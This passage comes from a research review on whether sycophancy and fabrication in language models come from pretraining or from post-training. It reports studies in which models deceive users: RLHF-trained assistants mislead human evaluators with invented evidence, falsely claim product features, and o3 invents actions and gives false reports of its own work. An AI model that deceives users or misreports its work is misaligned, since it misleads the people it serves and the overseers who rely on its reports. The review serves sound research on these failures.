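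A more serious doubt was whether the model with zero steps of RLHF was a base model. In an earlier Anthropic project, RLHF had started from a model fine-tuned to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, a technique called context distillation. If the zero-step model had been trained this way, its agreement could have come from those conversations. However, the 2022 paper describes the model as pretrained, and Perez, when asked, said the team had used no context distillation. That leaves little reason for doubt, although outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's internal models.

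Google's models gave results similar to Anthropic's. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested PaLM base models and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, on all three sets of opinion questions. Agreement rose with model size in both. In the base models, it rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised agreement by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. This tuning was a form of SFT, so preference rewards can't explain the increase.

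The effect of size may reflect comprehension as well as a tendency to agree. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which answer matches the user's view. A model that can't identify it would score about 50% even if it was inclined to agree. This inability is a less convincing explanation for the scores of OpenAI's base models, which stayed near 50% even at the largest size.

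SFT can also reduce agreement, depending on the training examples. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's stated opinion, and its agreement with users on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%.

Newer base models agree with users more often than OpenAI's did. Yang and colleagues tested three with only 3 to 8 billion parameters on Perez's questions, and all three sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time. Chatbot transcripts and instruction data in recent pretraining corpora could have caused this. The comparison is rough, though, because nostalgebraist used one of the three question sets and measured answer probabilities, while Yang and colleagues had a judge model grade written answers. Base models from different developers may also differ in how much they agree, in which case the conflicting results from 2022 and 2023 could all be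 correct.

### A model's lead and a claim's push

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether a claim changes an answer depends on how strongly the model favored its own answer beforehand and on how far the claim moves it. They measure these separately:

lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the claimed answer)

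push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. The right answer's lead, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln(60 ÷ 20), or about 1.1. An assistant trained from that model gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. The user then says "I think the answer is B", which reduces the right answer's lead by 2 in both models. The base model switches to B, which now leads by 0.9, while the assistant still favors the right answer by 2.6.

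The same thing can happen across a whole test. If the base model's leads on four questions are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, a push of 2 from the user's claim changes three of its answers. If post-training triples every lead, the same push changes only one. The assistant's flip rate is then 25%, compared with 75% for the base model, even though the claim moves both models equally. The larger leads would also make the assistant less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right.

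Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each with a base model and versions trained from it. The lineages were OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 and the Llama 3.1 assistant share a base model, so the study covers only four base models.

The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions and showed each question alone and with each of 40 added sentences, most of them claims about the answer. The claim could come from the user, a professor, a stranger or a note left on a desk. Some sentences described the speaker as unreliable, such as a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The wording ranged from "I think the answer might be B" to "I insist the answer is B". The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so they didn't need a judge model.

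Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the question set. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points, though it rose by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. Within a model, the push from "I think the answer is B" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers. The lead varied much more, so it mostly determined which answers flipped.

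### Deference in base models

All four base models deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked those claims in much the same order as the assistants made from them. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor moves the model more than the unreliable stranger does, and whether a user who insists moves it more than one who is guessing. They tested these across five pairs of base and released models and four question sets. The comparison had the same result before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases, when about 100 would match by chance.

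Some of the shared preferences are odd, which makes it more likely that the assistants inherited them. For example, a professor who "said" the answer was B usually moved the models more than one who "insisted" on it. But the 200 cases aren't independent, since two of the five pairs share a base model and every pair faced the same questions. The ten comparisons also leave out many pairs of claims, and post-training rearranged the middle of the ranking. The result is good evidence that the larger differences between claims come from pretraining, but not that the whole ranking does.

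Much of the push toward an answer came from merely mentioning it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, yet it produced between half and all of the push from a professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the push from a user who insisted. This kind of repetition bias would raise a model's deference score even if the model gave no weight to the speaker.

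In the base models, the opinion of a professor or the user added about 1 to the push beyond that effect, multiplying the odds of the claimed answer by about 2.7. The unreliable stranger's opinion added almost nothing. After post-training, a professor's or user's opinion added 2 to 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, multiplying the odds by about 7 to 55. In Llama 3.1 and the models trained from it, the amount stayed close to the base model's.

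Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining. Their conclusion fits the order in which models rank claims better than it fits the strength of the deference. In three of the four model families, post-training produced roughly half or more of the extra weight that the finished assistant gave to a professor or user.

Some of what post-training added was useful. Post-trained models gave less weight to an unreliable speaker than to a bare mention of the option, which no base model clearly did. The discount was largest in the Qwen2.5 assistants with 14 to 72 billion parameters, at about 4 in log-odds.

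Larger base models weren't much firmer than smaller ones. Their leads stayed between 2 and 5 from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and claims shifted the large models about as far as the small ones. In plain text, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had a typical lead of 3.5, smaller than the 8-billion-parameter assistant's 5.0.

### Firmness in a larger set of models

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) made the same separation in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the pressure came in the same prompt, so the study tested deference. It included only questions on which the model favored the right answer without pressure.

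Claims by an expert changed 55% of answers on average. A user's claim changed 17% of answers when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. Prompts that described the user as a child or a professor, without endorsing an answer, changed fewer than 1% of answers. These control prompts also didn't name an option, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the repetition that Yao and colleagues measured.

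On identical questions, base models flipped 23.3% of the time and tuned models 16.3%. Tuning raised the lead by a median of 10.75 in log-odds, but it also increased the push by a median of 2.67. Because the tuned models' leads were about four times as spread out, De Marez and colleagues also divided each model's push by the spread of its leads, and found no reliable difference between base and tuned models on that scale. The tuned models flipped less because they started with larger leads, and neither scale gives good evidence that tuning made them harder to push.

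Tuning doesn't lower the flip rate in every model. When De Marez and colleagues compared the two versions of each model under the claim that affected it most, the tuned version did better in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. A study that used only very small models could therefore disagree with one that used larger models and conclude that tuning increases deference.

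Reducing overconfidence could make models defer more to users. De Marez and colleagues point out that training a model to be less confident may shrink the lead its correct answers have over wrong ones. In the earlier example, an assistant with probabilities of 95% and 1% resisted a push of 2. If calibration training returned those probabilities to 60% and 20%, the same push would change its answer. No one has yet shown that this happens in practice, but a developer who improves calibration should also test for deference.

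### Capitulation to an objection

Firmness should also help a model keep its answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested this by letting each model answer a question and then replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the correctly answered questions into five equal groups by the size of the lead, to compare models at similar levels of certainty.

The base models mostly kept their answers. The three that still answered with a letter dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every group, and close to none in the group with the largest leads. The exceptions were the two least certain groups for Qwen2.5 and a question set with only two options.

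The released assistants dropped more than half of their least certain answers, and Llama 3.1's assistant dropped nearly all of them. Even in the most certain group, the assistants dropped between 6% and 52% of their answers. Post-training had increased their leads, so a lack of firmness can't explain this. However, Yao and colleagues didn't subtract from these shares the rate at which each model would change its answer after a neutral message.

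The increase in capitulation was already present after SFT, but later stages had different effects across models. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. Blank and colleagues likewise found that the developers' own DPO stage lowered capitulation in Tülu 3. In OLMo 2, capitulation rose after SFT and again at each later stage.

Naming another answer had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with only 12% to 52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt. At every stage after pretraining, OLMo 2 changed all the answers in its most certain group. But Qwen2.5's assistant changed only about a quarter of its most certain answers, and nearly all of its least certain ones.

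Base models sometimes gave in to this stronger objection too. Llama 3.1's base model changed its answer on about half the questions, however strongly it had favored its first answer, whereas Mistral's kept nearly all the answers it was most certain of. The finding that base models rarely give in therefore applies to objections that offer neither a reason nor another answer.

Repetition could explain part of this pattern. By the second turn, the model's first answer is in the text, so if the user names no other option, a tendency to repeat that letter would look like confidence in it. Once the user says "B", both letters are in the text and the tendency could favor either. Repetition can't explain all of it, because the base models kept their answers more often when their leads were larger. One could measure its contribution by inserting a wrong first answer and checking whether the base model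 keeps it just as often.

The tests were also limited to two turns, and the models answered with a letter without reasoning first. An assistant that explained its first answer, or worked through the problem again after the objection, might behave differently.

### Opposite conclusions about Olmo 3

The wording of the objection also helps explain why two groups of researchers disagree about sycophancy in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues concluded that it emerges during DPO, while Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training plays only a secondary role. Both groups tested the same three post-training checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares Blank and colleagues' test with SycEval, the closest of the three tests that Yang and colleagues used.

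| | Multiple-choice test | SycEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 from MMLU, answered with a letter | 500 in mathematics and 500 in medicine, answered freely |
| Questions scored | Ones that all 49 models in the study got right | Ones that the checkpoint itself got right |
| Objections | 11 wordings, none naming another answer | Always argue for a specific wrong answer |
| Timing | After the model's answer | Half after the answer, half before the question |
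| Scoring | Whether the letter changes | Whether a judge model marks the new answer wrong |
| Rate after SFT | 12.5% | 60.5% |
| Rate after DPO | 31.6% | 63.8% |
| Rate in the final model | 33.0% | 67.9% |

In Blank and colleagues' data, the apparent effect of DPO depends heavily on how the objection is worded. For the six objections that named a wrong option, the capitulation rate was 97.5% after SFT, 96.7% after DPO and 94.5% in the final model. Averaged over all 17 objections, the rate rose from 42.5% after SFT to 54.6% after DPO. Depending on which objections are used, the same two checkpoints could support the claim that DPO more than doubled capitulation, raised it by 12 percentage points or had almost no effect.

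When an option was named, DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. That can't explain the small rise on SycEval, where the SFT model gave in to only 60.5% of objections. Timing might explain part of it, because half of SycEval's objections come before the question and so test deference. If DPO left the rate for that half unchanged, the overall rise of 3.3 points would mean a rise of 6.6 points in the other half, which is still much smaller than the 19 points on the multiple-choice test.

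The choice of questions probably matters too. Only 7.3% of the MMLU questions that Blank and colleagues tried were answered correctly by all 49 models, and these were mostly simple factual ones. The SFT model was probably confident in many of those answers, which would explain why a vague objection rarely changed them and why DPO had so much room to raise the rate. SycEval's mathematics problems let the model write out its working again, so it can check the user's answer instead of just choosing a letter. Neither study varied these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

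Both studies found that DPO increased capitulation in Olmo 3 and reduced it in Tülu 3. Their broader conclusions differ partly because they cover different behaviors. Yang and colleagues based theirs on nine comparisons, six of which involved opinions or personal advice rather than a user objecting to an earlier answer. Blank and colleagues didn't test the Olmo 3 base model, so their result shows that DPO increased capitulation after SFT, but not how much the base model capitulated.

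### High scores in base models

Base models gave in to 59% to 78% of objections on SycEval, which is the strongest evidence against the view that they rarely capitulate. But SycEval's objections always name a wrong answer, and Yao and colleagues also found frequent switching under that condition. Llama 3.1's base model, tested in both studies, gave in to 59% of SycEval's objections and switched on about half the questions when Yao and colleagues' user named another answer. The questions and prompts differed, but the two results are close enough that they don't conflict. The "Revised Answer:" label in SycEval's prompts for base models may also have made them give in more often.

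Olmo 3's base model had the highest rate, 78%, but its mid-training included instruction data, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of training on ordinary web text.

Some apparent agreement is only a preference for a particular label. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. They chose posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and asked the models to give their verdict as a single label. Olmo 3's base model cleared the poster in 99.7% of cases and SmolLM3's in 0.2%. Each base model gave almost every post the same label, so neither score is much evidence of how sycophantic the model is.

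*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) is another apparent counterexample. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged their answers with objections such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma 3 4B gave up 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 3.2 3B gave up 51.7%. Yao and colleagues cite this as evidence that base models give in about half the time, whereas Blank and colleagues cite the same study to support the view that sycophancy originates in post-training.

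The confusion seems to come from the word "base", which Genadi and colleagues use in their results for a model whose activations they haven't altered, the baseline for their attempts to reduce sycophancy. One of their example responses begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which sounds much more like an assistant than a pretrained model. If both models were assistants, their rates fit the other evidence that post-trained models often give in when a user objects without giving a reason. Running the same test on the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 would show whether there is a real exception.

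## Whether post-training creates fabrication or makes it more confident

Base models fabricate before any assistant training. When asked about an obscure film, they usually supply a name, and the bound on facts seen only once in training explains why many of these names must be wrong. The dispute is over whether post-training adds false answers, removes some, or mainly makes the model more confident in the ones it already gave.

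### Three quantities in one rate

A "hallucination rate" can mix three things: how often the model answers instead of abstaining, how often its answers are wrong, and how sure it is when it is wrong. Multiplying the three gives the rate of confident errors:

confident errors ÷ questions = (answers ÷ questions) × (wrong answers ÷ answers) × (confident errors ÷ wrong answers)

Suppose a base model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 600 wrong, six of them with at least 95% confidence. The assistant trained from it answers only 500 of the questions and gets 250 wrong, 50 of them with at least 95% confidence. Post-training has cut false answers by more than half but multiplied confident ones by about eight. Researchers would therefore conclude that post-training reduces fabrication if they counted all false answers, but that it increases fabrication if they counted only the confident ones.

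### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions to compare five base models with the assistants made from them. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Model (base → assistant) | Wrong answers | Confident errors | Share of errors that were confident | Accuracy of confident answers |
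|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10,622 → 12,971 | 97 → 1,366 | 0.9% → 10.5% | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12,036 → 13,761 | 50 → 1,768 | 0.4% → 12.8% | 97% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,947 → 12,090 | 38 → 596 | 0.4% → 4.9% | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 9,423 → 11,652 | 56 → 560 | 0.6% → 4.8% | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10,668 → 12,512 | 104 → 2,061 | 1.0% → 16.5% | 96% → 77% |

Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, but wrong answers rose by only 14% to 24%. Nearly all of the increase in confident errors therefore came from greater confidence in wrong answers. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes.

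The prompts asked for only the name of an entity, so the experiment can't show whether post-training made the models more or less willing to abstain. It is also unclear whether post-training made them wrong more often, because the reported figures conflict. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main results, but the appendix's separate figures for the two question sets imply a rise from about 36% to 48%. Confident errors increase greatly in every version of the results, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3 8B, it is 35-fold in the main results and tenfold in a test of the chat template.

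That template test gave the assistants the same questions with and without chat markup. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base, two worked examples | Assistant, chat template | Assistant, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the new weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their results support this only for Mistral, and only barely. Without the template, 51% of the rise in confident errors remained in the Mistral assistant, compared with 34% in Qwen3 and 15% in Llama 3. Even these shares are doubtful, because the bare prompt also left out the two worked examples and the instruction to give only a name. If an assistant replied in full sentences, the extra tokens could also change whether its answers passed the 95% threshold.

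### What each training stage adds

The appendix follows Tülu 3 through its post-training. Its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so length can't explain much of the change.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 96% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 92% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 88% |
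| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 87% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, the largest proportional rise, while DPO added the most errors, 363. The model also became confident in far more right answers, but the error rate among its confident answers roughly tripled compared with the base model.

A series of Mistral models shows how answer length can hide an increase in confident errors after post-training. With the confidence threshold at 95%, the base model made 186 confident errors, compared with 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "official" lowered its average confidence. With the threshold at 80%, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

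Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Training therefore rewards a wider gap even when both answers name someone the model knows nothing about. To test this, they trained a Mistral assistant for ten epochs with ordinary DPO and with a version that caps the gap, using a lower cap where the model is less certain. Confident errors under ordinary DPO rose from 1,615 at the start to 2,409 after eight epochs, compared with 1,559 under the capped version. After one epoch, however, there were 1,630 under ordinary DPO and 1,591 under the capped version. Unlimited widening can therefore produce confident errors, but a developer who makes a single pass through the preference data would see little of this effect.

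### Reasoning training and lost abstention

Studies of reasoning models measure how often models answer rather than decline, which Huang and colleagues left out. These studies mostly use unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a missing quantity, so any definite answer is a fabrication.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered four models' refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable mathematics problems before this training and 8% after it. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so earlier post-training may have taught it some of the caution that reinforcement learning removed.

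*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that SFT sharply reduced Tülu 3's abstention on questions that omit necessary information, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. RLVR reduced it further, although post-training improved abstention on some other kinds of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites another result from the same benchmark. Across two pairs of models, abstention was on average 24% lower in the model with reasoning training than in the one without it.

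Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models identify unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. After comparing the models with their instruction-tuned versions, the paper attributes their weaker abstention to reasoning fine-tuning.

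Reasoning models also do worse on some questions that have answers. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of released models on three truthfulness tests and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models. In four of the pairs, however, the reasoning model had learned by imitating reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so those results are evidence about learning from demonstrations, although Li and Ng attribute the pattern to rewards. One of the three tests asks the model to pick the true answer from two candidates, which measures judgment more than fabrication.

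Their explanation starts from the right-or-wrong reward used in RLVR. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of the training signal divided by the square of its average is (1 − *p*)/*p*. That ratio is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 99 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so learning on hard questions is very noisy. Li and Ng argue that the model must keep its answers varied to find the rare successes, and that this variety also produces more false statements. Finally, a model that is certain of a wrong answer never samples the right one, so it earns no reward and training doesn't correct it.

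The last argument explains why a confident error can survive training, but not how it arose. The claim about variety fits poorly with Tülu 3, whose answers became less varied during RLVR. The entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.15 to 1.94.

### Learning false facts from rewarded reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model specific falsehoods. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a novel. Its reasoning falsely states that the author was born in Leeds, but it then gives the right name. The reward applies to the whole response, so training raises the probability of both the false birthplace and the right answer.

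In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied six Qwen and Olmo models during reinforcement learning. They collected false statements from responses with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question that offered the falsehood among other plausible options. After a model was rewarded for a response, its later checkpoints chose the falsehood in that response 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The rise was 0.17 points for falsehoods the models wrote in response to questions outside the training set, so a general increase in confidence is unlikely to explain the result.

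Reasoning models often propose an idea, reject it and try another. This helps in mathematics, but the models memorized false statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they hadn't. The effect was also larger for harder questions, probably because this training algorithm divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65. If seven succeed, each gets only 0.38. Training therefore reinforces the false statements in a rare success on a hard question about seven times as strongly as those in a common success on an easy one.

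Rewarding the models for falsehoods also made them abstain less often. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above", the models chose that answer 7.23 points less often after this training than before. A small KL penalty lowered the memorization score on one of the two datasets by only 0.52 points, and another epoch of training didn't erase what the models had memorized.

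A forced choice among options can't show how often a model would volunteer the falsehood in conversation, but Atmakuru and Goyal found that the models also became more likely to write it in response to the original question. The models had produced each falsehood before the reward reinforced it, so in this experiment post-training strengthened fabrications that already occurred.

Li and Ng propose a remedy that would address this mechanism. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a reference text and scores it +1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer, and training pushes the probability of a contradicted sentence in a successful response down instead of up. They report fewer hallucinations and better reasoning with this method, but it needs a trustworthy reference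 for every question.

### Rewards for convincing people

Ignorance and noisy training can't explain why some fabrications become more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B base model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, then trained it further with reward models based on human judgments. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. A second experiment rewarded a model for programs that passed two simple tests, and programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

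The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, for items that the model got wrong both before and after reward training.

| Task and reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

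People's overall approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the later model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

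Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence. Before reward training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but afterwards it included statistics that a reader found authoritative. Reward training therefore made existing fabrication harder to detect here. The starting model had already learned how to argue by training on human demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how often a base model would invent evidence.

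Rewards can also raise the number of false claims, including claims that contradict information in the prompt. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant with access to product details that the customer couldn't see. The paper compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. A judge model recorded how often the assistant said a product had the feature the customer wanted.

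| What the assistant was told | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is the clearest case where explaining fabrication requires an incentive, because the assistant had been given the true answer. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products to estimate what it treated as true when it wasn't addressing a customer. Its claims to customers matched these estimates much less closely after RLHF. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. Answer-letter probabilities are an imperfect measure of what a model represents as true, but the finding that false claims increased doesn't depend on them.

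Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF increased deception much more when the feature was unknown than when it was absent. The increases are more similar when the percentages are converted to log-odds, the scale used in the formula for preference rewards. Training added about 3.0 to the log-odds of claiming an unknown feature and 2.8 to those of claiming an absent one, so much of the difference in the final rates was present before this training.

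Unverified claims rose by 55.6 points in the shopping scenarios, where the reward applied, compared with 9.4 points across a broader set of assistant roles and 4.2 points on political questions.

### Invented actions and false reports of work

An assistant can also fabricate an account of its own work. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 made up actions it had supposedly taken, including using a laptop. OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning, so the rewards in that training are an obvious possible cause.

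Some of o3's fabrications are hard to explain as a result of rewards in post-training. For example, it has told users that it spent a weekend reading a document it had processed in seconds. Users are unlikely to believe this, and believing it wouldn't make them happier with the answer. A person given the same task might truthfully say it, so the claim looks like imitation of human writing. But a reward for answers that look well checked could favor false claims to have run code. Imitation and reward could both contribute to fabrication in the same model, and outsiders can't measure how much each contributes without o3's base model and reward data.

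A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a false claim wasn't an innocent mistake. Halstead and Westover describe requests that led o3-mini to claim it had completed tasks beyond its ability. In one, the user asked for the output of some code and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that the reasoning behind such answers frequently showed an intention to deceive. They suggest that the behavior could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its policies, but they also offer other hypotheses and experiments to test them. Such reasoning shows that the model had information contradicting its report, but not which training stage made the false report likely.

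Post-training can also make models admit to fabrication. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the results, reports that on five hallucination tests, a version of GPT-5 fabricated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and fabricated without admitting it in 2.9%. It also confessed to fabrications it hadn't made in 11% of cases.

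The model confessed after about 93% of its fabrications and about 21% of its honest answers, so a confession is evidence that an answer is false. But the model still fabricated in about 42% of cases, so training it to report fabrications afterwards did not stop it from fabricating.

### Training models to abstain

Defenders of post-training can reply that these failures come from particular data and rewards. Experiments by Gekhman et al. and Kang et al. support this, since demonstrations or rewards that favored abstention reduced fabrication. But such training can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered.

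*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured this drawback in models that answer using retrieved documents. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with a method called Trust-Align raised its correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions on which the trained model abstained. The researchers conclude that such training moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

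The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while the test also accepts answers from memory. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reported a less drastic result using SFT followed by reinforcement learning, starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In the *DeclineCraft* tests, its model still attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions.

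Prompting a model to be cautious is a poor substitute for training. Huang and colleagues told an assistant to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed only 5.6% of its confident errors, and it also removed about a third of its confident right answers. Telling a model to abstain when unsure can do little about false answers that it gives with near certainty.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that post-training won't solve the problem unless benchmarks also change how they score abstention. It says this claim would be refuted if post-training brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable abstention test without any scoring reform. The argument is plausible as an account of companies' incentives, but a developer can reward abstention in training even if public benchmarks don't. OpenAI, for example, released the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini without waiting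 for such a reform.

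## Which experiments can separate inherited from installed tendencies

Finding where fabrication comes from requires a comparison in which one possible source changes and the others stay the same. Training a model to abstain shows only that post-training can suppress fabrication. The table lists six designs, ordered from least to most specific about causes.

| Design | What stays the same | What remains open | Cost |
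|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after pair (a base model and its assistant) | Pretraining | Which stage, data or reward made the difference | Running two published models |
| Full stage series (a checkpoint after every stage) | All training before the stage in question | Which part of the stage mattered, and whether it would matter on another base | Running published checkpoints |
| Sibling models (several assistants from one base) | Pretraining | Which of many differences between the recipes mattered | Running published models |
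| Crossed bases and recipes | The recipe across bases, and the base across recipes | Which property of the base or recipe mattered | One post-training run per combination and seed |
| Changed reward or labels | The starting model, the prompts and often the answers | Where the starting tendency came from | Two or more runs of one stage |
| Changed pretraining data | The architecture, the rest of the corpus and the post-training | Whether other text has the same effect | About 20,000 GPU-hours per run for a 7-billion-parameter model |

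Comparing a model before and after post-training shows only the net change. If SFT lowers capitulation by 20 points and preference training raises it by 20, the comparison shows no change. Measuring the model after each stage, as Yang and colleagues did, would reveal both effects. But developers nearly always run SFT first, so even these measurements can't show how the same preference data would affect a base model that demonstrations haven't already changed.

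Sibling models share the same pretraining, but their post-training recipes usually differ in data, rewards and length at once. For example, Meta's own assistant, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 all start from Llama 3.1 8B. A habit that all three share might come from that base or from similar post-training, since many developers train on answers from the same few frontier models.

Changing one ingredient avoids this problem. Blank and colleagues, for example, reversed only the preference labels. Such an experiment can show that a reward can install a tendency, and changing the pretraining text can show that text can produce one. Crossing is less specific, because two base models differ in many ways, but it measures both influences on the same scale and shows whether they depend on each other.

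### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers apply the same two post-training recipes to each of two base models and measure how often each of the four resulting assistants abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rates in this table are invented.

| Invented capitulation rates | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Base B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
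| Average | 35% | 45% | |

The base effect is the difference between the row averages, 55 − 25 = 30 points. The recipe effect is the difference between the column averages, 45 − 35 = 10 points. The interaction is how much the recipe effect differs between the bases, (60 − 50) − (30 − 20) = 0. Here the base accounts for most of the difference between the assistants, so "mostly inherited" would be a fair description.

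It wouldn't fairly describe capitulation as a whole. All four assistants give in at least 20% of the time, and the design can't show where that shared tendency comes from. The table would look the same whether every web corpus or every post-training recipe taught some capitulation.

A second invented table shows a recipe that affects only one of the bases.

| Invented capitulation rates | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
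|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Base B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | |

The base effect and the recipe effect are now both 20 points, and the interaction is (60 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 40 points. A team that worked only with base B would conclude that recipe 2 installs capitulation, while a team that used only recipe 2 would conclude that the tendency is inherited from base B. The high rate requires both base B and recipe 2, so neither "inherited" nor "installed" describes it correctly. This could happen if recipe 2 rewards agreement but only base B agrees often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

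Some interactions exist only on one scale. In the earlier example of preference training, the same incentive raised agreement from 20% to 65% in one model and from 2% to 13% in another. That is an interaction of about 34 percentage points, but the incentive moved both models equally in log-odds. The interaction in the second table appears on both scales, because recipe 2 does not change base A. Researchers should report results on both scales, or at least say in advance which one they will use.

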